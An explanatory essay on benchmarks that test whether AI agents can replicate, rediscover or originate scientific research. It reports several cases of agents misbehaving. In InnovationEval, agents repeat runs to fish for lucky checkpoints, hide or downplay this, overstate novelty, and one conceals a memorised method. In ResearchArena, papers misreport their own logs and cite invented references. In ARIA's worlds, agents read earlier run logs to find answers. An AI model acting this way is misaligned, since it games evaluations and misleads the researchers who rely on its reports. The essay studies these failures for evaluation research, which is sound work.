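In astrophysics, much research consists of analysing public data, so an agent can replicate it without making new observations. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks. The agent receives the data, instructions and the paper with the answers removed, but no code. It has to submit numbers that fall within a tolerance set by the original researchers. The easiest tasks, such as counting the stars in a catalogue that meet four criteria, would take a specialist a few minutes. The hardest, such as rebuilding the part of a cosmological simulation that calculates gravitational forces, would take weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average score of 22%.

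That was in October 2025, and less than two months later Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite an analysis by Thais and colleagues that found contradictory performance on the two benchmarks. They describe the benchmarks as similar in method and infer that at least one of them does not measure the intended ability well enough.

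The contradiction is smaller than it appears from the headline scores, which come from different models with different harnesses. Sonnet 4.5 scored 22% on ReplicationBench. On CORE-Bench, before the developers corrected the marking, it scored 44% with the standard harness and 62% with Claude Code. The best available comparison for one model with a simple harness is therefore 44% on CORE-Bench against 22% on ReplicationBench.

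The remaining gap probably has a lot to do with the code, because agents repair and run an existing program in CORE-Bench but have to write one in ReplicationBench. In the CORE-Bench logs that Nadgir and colleagues analysed, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they fixed a specific fault in the original code, compared with 68% when they gave up on it and wrote their own. The difference was just as large on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches. Agents may have resorted to rewriting when a run was already going badly, so the figures probably exaggerate the effect, but they are consistent with the two benchmarks measuring different skills.

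Scoring also differs, since a ReplicationBench task may require several numbers and an answer earns no credit if any of them is wrong. Field is a less likely explanation, because agents also did well when Nadgir and colleagues gave them physics papers with code, though there were only five such papers.

An experiment could settle much of this. Ye and colleagues received the original code for the astrophysics papers, so testers could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. If the code raised scores to near the CORE-Bench level, the two benchmarks would be measuring different things, and both could be valid. If scores stayed low, Bisht and colleagues would have a stronger case, because disagreement between tests is evidence against their validity only if the tests are meant to measure the same thing.

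### Only a goal and a baseline

Epoch AI's InnovationEval withholds the paper as well as the code. Owen and Bye (2026) published its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* on 9 October. The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published in January 2026. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on huge amounts of text. The model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

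Owen and Bye gave the task to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had to invent a new post-training method that outperformed a strong existing one. They each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

The score is the agent's improvement over the baseline as a share of SDPO's improvement:

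(agent's result − baseline) / (SDPO's result − baseline).

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a method that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of the human gain. The agent can match the full human gain with any new method, not just SDPO. This makes the test fairer than IdeaTaste, where proposals earn credit only for resembling human papers.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying older methods that it had access to. Sol's method also made training much slower, and the extra time could instead be spent training for longer with another method. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time, and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

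Both agents nevertheless reported improvements. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If identical runs differ with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true mean, even if the new method does nothing. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

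In their write-ups, the agents also exaggerated how new their methods were. They explained at length mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the existing work these were based on. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the agents were deliberately cheating or confused. Either way, a person has to check every claim before using an agent's research.

The test has so far used only one hidden method, which may be unusually hard to match. The human standard is also a published success. Other researchers may have tried to improve on the same baseline and failed, and they would not have published a paper for Epoch AI to choose. A typical researcher with 3,000 hours of computing might also score well below 100%. Epoch AI could check this by giving several researchers the same task and budget. The low scores show that these two agents could not match a good published result, but they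 don't show that the agents did worse than most researchers would have.

### Runs that began with the answer

An agent may fail at rediscovery because it never has the right idea or because it can't make the idea work. Owen and Bye could partly separate these explanations because some of the agents already knew the answer.

While the results were being prepared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Both models had more recent training data, which probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any agent by starting from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the method, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 began implementing SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. It presented a different change as its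 main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. This made the task similar to PaperBench, with a single paper and a large computing budget. Neither this agent nor the two with memorised knowledge matched the published result.

These runs suggest that better ideas alone would not have been enough. Fable 5.1's run is the most informative because the model had a good idea, tested it and abandoned it. Its negative results would have looked like evidence against the method to a researcher who didn't know about SDPO. If agents often make this mistake, they may also discard good ideas of their own, and a low rediscovery score will underestimate their ability to form ideas.

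With more runs, testers could estimate how much of an agent's shortfall comes from lacking the idea. Suppose an agent achieves 15% of the human gain without the paper and 60% with it. Supplying the idea then accounts for 45 percentage points, and the 40 points still missing are most likely due to poor execution. This calculation assumes that SDPO would achieve its published gain with the agents' starting code and computing budget. The best way to check is to have a person run SDPO under the same conditions.

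### What success would show

A successful replication is evidence that an agent can carry out a research idea, but hardly any evidence that it can come up with one. Carrying out the work is also easier than in new research, because the agent knows that the result is achievable. If its first attempt fails, it can reasonably conclude that it made a mistake and keep looking for it, whereas a researcher trying something new has to consider that the idea may be wrong.

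Replication also tests whether a system checks its work, but only if the system can't see the result it is supposed to reach. If an agent reads in the bird paper that errors fell to 25% but gets 28% itself, it may repeat the training until a run happens to give 25%. ReplicationBench removes the results from the paper, while PaperBench leaves them in, so a match on ReplicationBench is stronger evidence that the agent did the analysis properly.

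In most of these tests, the published result counts as correct. An agent that found a bug in the bird paper's code would lose marks for reporting a different error rate, although finding the bug would be a research contribution. REPRO-Bench, which *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* also discusses, is better in this respect because it deliberately includes social science papers that reproduce badly, and the agent has to judge how reproducible each paper is. Agents have so far done poorly on it. Testers could build similar tasks in other fields by planting errors in sound papers, then measuring how many an agent finds and how often it reports an error that isn't there.

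Reliable checking would be especially valuable for research done by AI. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records of runs that others need to repeat the work exactly. A skilled replicating agent could make up for some missing information, but it could not determine how many failed runs the original system had left out.

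A successful rediscovery is also evidence of invention if the system had not seen the answer. Astra searched for SDPO by name, which showed that it had already encountered the method. A model that had learned the method's main idea but not its name might leave no such trace, and might be unable to identify the idea's source. Testers therefore need to know when a model's training data ends and to confirm that nothing in the starting code hints at the answer. Using unpublished papers, as in shadow evaluations of whole research projects, offers better protection.

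A rediscovery test includes only goals that somebody has already reached. Adding goals that nobody knows how to reach would show whether an agent reports failure honestly, something Sol and Fable 5 failed to do.

### Models trained only on older text

A hidden result is only useful as a test for a short time, because new models soon learn it. SDPO was less than a year old when Owen and Bye published their results, and the newest models had already learned it. A longer-lasting test is to train a model only on text from before a historical discovery and see whether it can make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested doing this with text up to 1911 and general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

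With such a test, graders would not have to guess at the value of the answer, because general relativity is already accepted as correct and important. Testers could keep using the same model for years without it learning the answer. They could also study discoveries that contradicted what experts believed, which Bisht and colleagues expect to be the hardest kind for a model trained on published work. One of their examples is Dan Shechtman's 1982 observation of a crystal pattern that accepted theory ruled out. Many scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but it later won him a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have rejected it too.

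Testers could check that prediction by showing Shechtman's measurements to a model trained on text up to 1981 and asking what explains them. They should also show it strange measurements from faulty equipment, since a model that treated every anomaly as a real effect would get Shechtman's case right for the wrong reason.

The main difficulty is that much less text survives from before 1911 than exists today. A model trained on it would probably be weaker in general, so its failure to find relativity might be weak evidence about whether modern models can invent things. As a control similar to the runs with a supplied paper, testers could give the old model Einstein's equations and see whether it can use them to calculate Mercury's orbit. If it can't, it lacks the mathematical skill to develop the theory, and its failure to invent the theory is uninformative. A more recent cutoff allows a stronger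 model but leaves fewer great discoveries to hide from it.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. An edition of a 1905 book may include a preface from 1950, and a library may record the wrong date. Developers usually train the model further on example conversations so that it can follow instructions, and the people or models writing them today know about relativity. Testers can look for leaks by asking the model about later events, but this can miss scientific ideas that the model learned without learning about those events.

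The wording of the question can give away even more. A tester who asks for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time has already supplied Einstein's central idea. Asking only what is wrong with current physics is fairer, but the model may then propose many theories, and a grader who knows the answer will recognise the right one, which nobody could have done in 1911. The model should therefore rank its own theories and say which observations would distinguish them before a grader checks whether general relativity is among them.

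## Finding explanations through experiment

A model trained only on text from before 1911 would have to work with measurements that other people chose. Testers can let an AI agent choose its own measurements by connecting it to a simulator, a program that calculates how some part of the world behaves under given conditions. The agent sets the conditions, reads the result and decides what to try next. At the end, it proposes a mechanism, an account of what causes what.

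### From a fusion puzzle to a score

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns 26 recent research problems into tests of this kind. (OpenAI's internal EUREKA-Bench is a different test.) Ten are in neuroscience, seven in astrophysics and the rest in four other fields. Scientists have partly solved each problem.

One problem concerns ARC, a planned fusion reactor that would hold hot plasma with magnetic fields. Two transport models, which describe how heat and particles move through the plasma, agree on how well it keeps its energy, but one predicts twice as much fusion power as the other. The agent has to explain the difference in predicted power. It can run a simulator with different magnetic fields, heating and transport models, for up to four hours on one graphics processor. It can also search the web, but Geng and colleagues block access to the research behind the problem.

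According to the physicists, differences in turbulence change how temperature and density are distributed in the plasma, which changes the power. GPT-6 Astra slightly raised or lowered the temperature or density at one place and recorded how five transport models responded. It found clear differences, but did not test whether another kind of turbulence would improve the reactor's performance. Claude Fable 5.1 suspected that one of its results came from a numerical setting, but didn't change the setting to check.

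The agent submits a written explanation, a program that makes predictions from it, and a log of its experiments. Three measures then determine the score:

- *Scientific constraints* are assumptions that specialists take for granted. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately check whether the mechanism contradicts any of them.
- *Predictive accuracy* is how well the program predicts data the agent has not seen. Each prediction criterion earns between 0 and 1 point.
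- *Scientific insights* are yes-or-no questions about what the mechanism can explain. The benchmark has 306 of them. Each judge tries to derive the answer from the mechanism, running more simulations if necessary, and gives one point for a complete derivation.

If a mechanism satisfies every constraint, its *conditioned score* is

(accuracy points + insight points) / (prediction criteria + insight questions).

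If it violates even one constraint, the score is zero. The final figure is the average of the two judges' scores.

Suppose a task has three prediction criteria and nine insight questions. An agent's predictions earn 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 points, so its accuracy is 2.1/3, or 70%. Both judges answer yes to three of the nine questions, so its insight score is 33%. The first judge finds no violated constraint and gives (2.1 + 3)/12, or 42.5%. The second finds one violation and gives zero, so the agent's score averages about 21%. Perfect predictions would have raised the first judge's score only to 50%, because there are more insight questions than prediction criteria.

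| | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems with a violated constraint | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 | 29.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 | 27.3% |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 | 63.7% |

Astra is nearly as accurate as the human scientists, but its insight score is less than half theirs. Fable 5.1 scored much higher than Astra on insight, but its mechanisms violated constraints more often, so the two have similar conditioned scores.

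### Prediction and insight

EurekaBench uses "insight" to mean something that lets people explain or expect things beyond the data that led to it. An agent can make better predictions without gaining one, as one of the geophysics tasks shows. The agent receives simulated records of a river's flow and has to recover 15 properties of the land that drains into it, such as how fast the snow melts. Some records contain almost no information about some properties. Astra's method moved its estimates of the uncertain properties towards the middle of their allowed range, which reduced the average error from 0.189 to 0.134 in one of its tests. This is a sensible way to guess, but Astra acknowledged that the adjustment gave no evidence about any particular river.

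Fable 5.1 produced a more useful result in the same task by identifying when a flow record can reveal each property. For instance, two soil properties measurably affect the flow only when dry soil limits evaporation. A hydrologist could use this to decide which rivers to measure.

Accuracy was a poor guide to insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the more accurate agent had the lower insight score in about 40% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if the two qualities were unrelated. Noise in the scores would push the figure towards 50%, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

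### Is the human comparison fair?

The human scores come from scientists' existing work on each problem, nearly all of it published. Such work can take a team years, whereas the agents had four hours. The insight questions also favour the scientists. Geng and colleagues and their specialists based them partly on findings from that work, and partly on open questions and the specialists' own suggestions. The scientists' mechanism will almost always answer a question based on their own finding. An agent gets no credit for an equally interesting discovery that none of the questions covers.

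Geng and colleagues showed Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems. The insights' contribution to its conditioned score then rose by 32.5 percentage points on a problem about a worm's nervous system and by 15.8 points on the fusion problem. Researchers never receive such a list, so these scores are not realistic, but they suggest that agents lose many points because they don't know which of many possible findings the testers want.

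Astra may have lost points by refusing to guess. One task on how worms navigate included questions about signals for turning and steering. The simulator reported the activity of individual nerve cells, but Astra wrote that it had no definition of the two signals. It asked for clarification and submitted "a checkpoint, not a successful scientific or executable submission". Fable 5.1 chose some cells to represent the signals and built a whole mechanism on that choice. Geng and colleagues criticise agents for such unsupported choices, but their insight score gives no credit for declining to make one. Caution may have helped Astra with the constraints, since an agent that makes few claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

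The comparison also favours the agents in other ways. They may have read the underlying papers in training, and specialists who reviewed some of the submissions thought the AI judges had been too generous. The judges also did some of the agents' work. When the judges had no simulator and could credit only insights the agent had stated and deliberately tested, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%.

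The comparison of accuracy, which was nearly a tie, is also unfair because the agents knew their predictions would be tested, while the scientists had not been trying to do well on this test.

A fusion specialist's review of several submissions on the ARC problem may be a better indication of the agents' level. The specialist rated Fable 5.1's submission the best, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. This is only one opinion on one problem, but it doesn't depend on the list of questions.

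As with InnovationEval, testers could make the comparison fairer by giving several researchers the same task and budget. They could also report results on the open questions separately from results on questions based on published findings. The scientists would have no head start on the open questions, and an agent that answered one correctly could be making a research contribution.

### Worlds with invented laws

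An agent working on a real problem may remember part of the explanation instead of finding it. ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, avoided this by making up the laws to be discovered. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five rules that don't hold on Earth. The agent, Albert, has three to six instruments and up to 24 hours to discover these rules. Its harness has separate roles for proposing hypotheses, choosing which to test and running the experiment.

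With GPT-5.5 as its model, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither version found more than three of the five rules in any of the other worlds. These results, from June 2026, are good evidence that AI systems can work out laws that aren't in any textbook, at least when the laws are few and the instruments can reveal everything relevant.

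The scoring is generous, however. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) explain in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, a fuller version of the same report, that it does not penalize false rules. An agent that finds three rules and invents two more gets the same score as one that finds three and stops. ARIA also counts only the best of three runs in each world. If an agent finds one, two and four rules in its three runs, it gets credit for four, although its average is 2.3. The scoring is harsher on partial rules, which get no credit.

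ARIA keeps the rules secret so that future models can't learn them in training. Outsiders therefore can't judge how unfamiliar the rules are. ARIA raises the concern that worlds designed with the help of AI models may be easier for such models to understand. Early versions leaked answers because some agents looked for the logs of previous runs, so ARIA now isolates each run.

An invented world has a complete answer key, so an agent can't lose credit for finding a true rule that the testers overlooked, as it can in EurekaBench. But the agent also benefits because somebody put a short, exact rule there to find. There may be no such rule in ecology or neuroscience. As with replication, even an agent with a perfect score adds nothing to the field.

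### Grading the evidence instead of the answer

*TruthInsightBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to test agents on real science without an answer key. The agent receives the data from one of 40 published studies and a neutral goal, and decides what to claim. It has no simulator, so it can reanalyse the data but can't collect more. An AI judge grades the evidence for each claim, whether or not the original study made that claim.

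| What the judge looks for | Points available | Share earned |
|---|---|---|
| A traceable path from the data to the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness to changes in data or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and tests of rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Confirmation on independent data | 10 | Under 1% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| A future observation that could refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

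The agents that Yang and colleagues tested could analyse data and report what they found, but rarely checked whether they were wrong. In one chemistry task, sharp spikes in the data look like a physical effect but may come from the method used to fill in values between measurements. An agent can check this by trying another method. The four harnesses tested all ran the same mid-range model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

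The hidden study still affects the score, because an agent gets up to 10 points for matching two of its findings. It gets up to 80 for the evidence behind its two best claims and up to 10 for making several decent claims, and it loses points for claims that its own results contradict. With the Claude Code harness, the average total was 60.3, of which 44.6 came from the two best claims. Making several claims can account for at most 10 of the other 15.7 points, so at least 5.7 came from matching the hidden findings. The agent evidently often reached something like the published conclusion, perhaps from memory, since the studies date from 2018 to 2024.

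None of the six categories covers whether a claim matters to anyone, so the high novelty scores are less impressive than they look. A claim about an obscure pattern in one dataset can easily be new just because no one had a reason to look for it.

### Accurate results that nobody understands

Mathematicians argued in September 2026 about whether AI can produce correct results without advancing a field. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that 25 Fields Medal winners had issued a declaration a week after AI solved one of mathematics' biggest open problems. Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced it as a joint declaration on mathematics and AI. The declaration describes a "severe misalignment" between recent uses of AI in science and the methods that have traditionally driven progress. Geng and colleagues quote this passage as a motivation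 for EurekaBench.

In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao welcomed the chance AI offers to study thousands of problems at once. But in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he worries that good open problems are a limited resource. He says even a rumour that somebody is working on one can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential, and researchers may then stop sharing promising directions. On this view, much of a problem's value lies in what people learn while working on it, and a quick answer can destroy that value. Collas (2026) supports a similar view by quoting the mathematician William Thurston: "What we are producing is human understanding."

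Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. His examples include computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians can work together to interpret an AI system's results afterwards, as they do with difficult human work.

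A result that nobody understands can still be a contribution if people can use it. If a program halved the bird model's errors in the rain, it would help anyone who records birds in wet weather, even if nobody knew why it worked. Theorists had reason to stop relying on the 3SUM assumption once they trusted the proof against it, whether or not they could follow the algorithm. But a program that accurately predicts ARC's power doesn't solve the fusion puzzle, because physicists wanted to know why their models disagreed. And without an explanation, a group studying frogs couldn't tell whether the bird program's method would work for them.

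Tao and Nguyen disagree mainly about what happens after AI finds an answer. In the 3SUM case, two experts soon simplified and extended the AI's work, which supports Nguyen. EurekaBench supports him less strongly, because the judges could derive insights from Fable 5.1's mechanisms that the agent had not stated. But people may not have time to interpret hundreds of AI results released on one day, and even a well-understood answer may teach them less than years of work on the problem would have. Researchers could study this by following AI and human results of similar importance for several years and counting the simpler proofs, new methods and further results that come from each.

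Judging the most original explanations may require waiting. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* points out that a better theory can make worse predictions for a long time, citing Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun. That model would have scored poorly on a test of predictive accuracy, and might also have scored poorly on insight questions written by the astronomers of his day.

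For less revolutionary explanations, testers can measure understanding without writing a list of insights. Geng and colleagues mention BoxingGym, a benchmark that tests whether one agent's explanation helps another agent predict outcomes it has not seen. The same method would work with people. Testers could give some physicists an agent's explanation of the fusion puzzle and others only its data, then ask both groups to predict the power of a larger reactor. If the first group predicted more accurately, the explanation would have taught them something.

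## Complete research projects graded by specialists

Testers supply the question and the instruments in a simulated world, but a complete project leaves much more to the agent. The agent receives a broad question or research direction and must return a finished paper, deciding what to test, when to abandon an idea and what the results mean. Such a paper has no answer key, so testers have tried three other ways of grading it.

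| | Blind peer review | Review by the authors of an unpublished paper | A rubric set by a scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The system or its developer | The authors, from their own paper | The scientist, as a follow-up to an earlier paper |
| Who grades | Conference reviewers who don't know which papers are AI-written | The authors, who do know | An AI judge, using conditions the scientist approved in advance |
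| What they grade | The paper | The paper | The paper, code and logs |
| Main weakness | Luck, and rejections that nobody reports | Very few papers, and graders with an approach of their own | One missed condition fails the whole paper |

Conference reviewers accepted a few AI-written papers in 2025, but specialists rejected papers by much stronger models in 2026. The later results looked worse because the graders read more closely and the testers reported every failure.

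### What an acceptance shows

The first successes came in blind review, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, wrote three papers for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

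Workshops are easy to get into. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that this workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three average submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), and two would typically be accepted. Zochi's result was more impressive because the main programme of a large conference is much harder to get into.

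Even there, acceptance depends heavily on luck. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by having two separate committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

The last two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. Suppose that two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 25. Only the first committee accepted around half of those 25, or 12 or 13 papers, so the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Two committees picking 25 papers each at random would disagree on 37 or 38 on average. Real reviewers do better, but a single acceptance is still weak evidence that a paper is good.

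As with the open problems in mathematics, readers also need to know the number of attempts, because a developer can submit 20 papers and announce only the one that reviewers accept. The AI Scientist-v2 team disclosed that it had submitted three.

### Reviewers who see only the paper

Submitting 20 papers would now cost very little. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three ordinary coding agents write 117 computer science papers, at about $9 each. In their set-up, ResearchArena, an agent receives a topic and brief guidelines, then chooses an idea, runs experiments and writes the paper. *FARS* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that produced 166 papers, and Zhang and colleagues put its cost at roughly $1,000 per paper.

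Specialists can't review papers at that rate, so developers turn to AI reviewers. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, reads only the manuscript. It gave the papers by Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10. The average human submission to ICLR 2025 would have scored 5.42.

Zhang and colleagues found two reasons to distrust this result. First, the tool can barely tell good human papers from bad ones. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. Second, the tool can't check whether the agent did what the paper describes. Scores fell when other AI reviewers could also read the code and logs. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper with its records.

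| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match their records | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

The second set of reviewers had access to the records but also used different models and instructions, so the fall in scores can't be attributed to access alone. The inspections are better evidence. They also show that honest reporting isn't enough, since Codex rarely misreported its work but often ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers would have met the standard of a leading conference.

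A newer system appears to do far better. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's research agent beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers. Two AI reviewers rated the agent's papers above the average accepted paper at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. These ratings add little evidence of quality, because one of the reviewers was the Stanford tool, which gave the agent's papers 5.7 but, in ResearchArena, gave an average of 5.34 even to papers that ICLR had rejected.

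The 86 improvements are stronger evidence. Nam and colleagues reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, compared the written methods with the code, and found no invented references among 1,814. But the developers ran these checks themselves, and the agents in InnovationEval also reported gains that shrank when outsiders checked them. Unlike many research questions, the problems also came with a published score to beat, so the system could always measure its progress.

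### Two unpublished papers and six days

Kirgis and colleagues designed *shadow evaluations* for questions of that kind. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then have the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

The two papers in the study were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but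 not when the data changed harmlessly.

The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. For each question, it had $3,000 of model credits, GPU time, its own computer and web access. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a helper agent that saw only the finished PDF.

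The agents initially had five days. They submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated as weak rejects, along with notes on what they would do with more time, so the team gave them a sixth day. The team also repaired a fault in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite. The authors then graded the papers.

| | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
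| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The engineering was not the problem. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. Nine of the 11 researchers who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues instead identify five ways in which the agents failed:

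- They misjudged what a publishable paper needs. The first agent picked five traits by hand, including formality and cheerfulness, and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each.
- They responded to criticism without creativity. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They didn't backtrack far enough. The second agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It then argued that no such alarm could exist and never returned to the original goal.
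- They managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and the first agent stopped exploring after five hours, having planned 42.
- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, although the limit was nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for that alone.

The second agent's paper shows why expert reviewers are useful. Its best result was an alarm that outperformed two existing ones on artificial data. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, recognised the method as either an exact copy of one published technique or a part of another. A conference reviewer from a neighbouring field could easily have given it credit for originality. Nguyen also noted that the alarm did much worse on real data, where its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (guessing scores 0.5).

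A rejected paper can also contain a small contribution. The first agent found that training a model to imitate only the style of a misbehaving model didn't make it misbehave more widely. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, considered this significant because it went against what researchers would expect. If the result holds up, it might count as a research contribution by the definition used here.

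To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did better at finding a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. The failures were therefore not specific to one model or harness, though the team spent less time adapting Codex than OpenClaw.

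### How much two rejections can show

The reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. There are signs that this affected them. In a side comment, Africa complained that the first AI paper missed the point of the paper he had helped to write. The reviewers were also co-authors of the evaluation, and its core team has argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon. Two of the team acknowledge this in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and say they would like people with opposing views to join future evaluations.

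Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, since many of the criticisms concern facts anyone can check. The traits were hand-picked, the paper was over the limit, and the second agent concluded from a few failed attempts that success was impossible. The agents' own AI reviewers, which had no rival approach to defend, made similar criticisms. That agreement is only weak support, though, because the helper agent never accepted a draft and might have rejected a good paper too.

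As with InnovationEval, testers could give a few human researchers the same task and budget. If the authors then graded a mixture of human and AI papers, they couldn't mark every paper down for being AI work, and any preference for their own approach would affect the grades of both groups.

The bigger limitation is that the sample has only two papers. Before the experiment, the survey's respondents gave an agent a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak accept. If that was right, both papers would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so two rejections can't show whether an agent never succeeds on such questions or succeeds on 30% of them.

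The logs contain more information than the two grades, because each run involved hundreds of decisions and the same mistakes appeared in all the runs. But people have to interpret logs, and the co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on their first ideas. The test may also have encouraged one of the failures. It required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had made no progress, so a paper about a negative result was the easiest way to finish.

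### A scientist's conditions, fixed in advance

A larger test needs faster grading. In October 2026, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 135 papers that nine agents wrote on 15 research directions. Ten scientists, almost all with present or past ties to US national laboratories, proposed the directions as follow-ups to their own work. Each direction had to be unpublished and worth publishing if done well.

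The goal of some directions is a better method, such as a way to reconstruct a function from fewer measurements. About half of the directions have no single number to improve. In one of these, the agent has to work out which experiments would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and a description of the task that includes every condition it has to meet. It has no time limit and can search the web. When it stops, the testers restart it and have it check its own work, up to five times. It then submits a paper, code and logs, which have to satisfy three separate conditions:

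- *Integrity*: the paper's claims match the code and the recorded results.
- *Completeness*: the submission contains everything the task requires, such as a plan written before the experiments and a log of each training run.
- *Sufficiency*: the work meets the scientist's own conditions for success.

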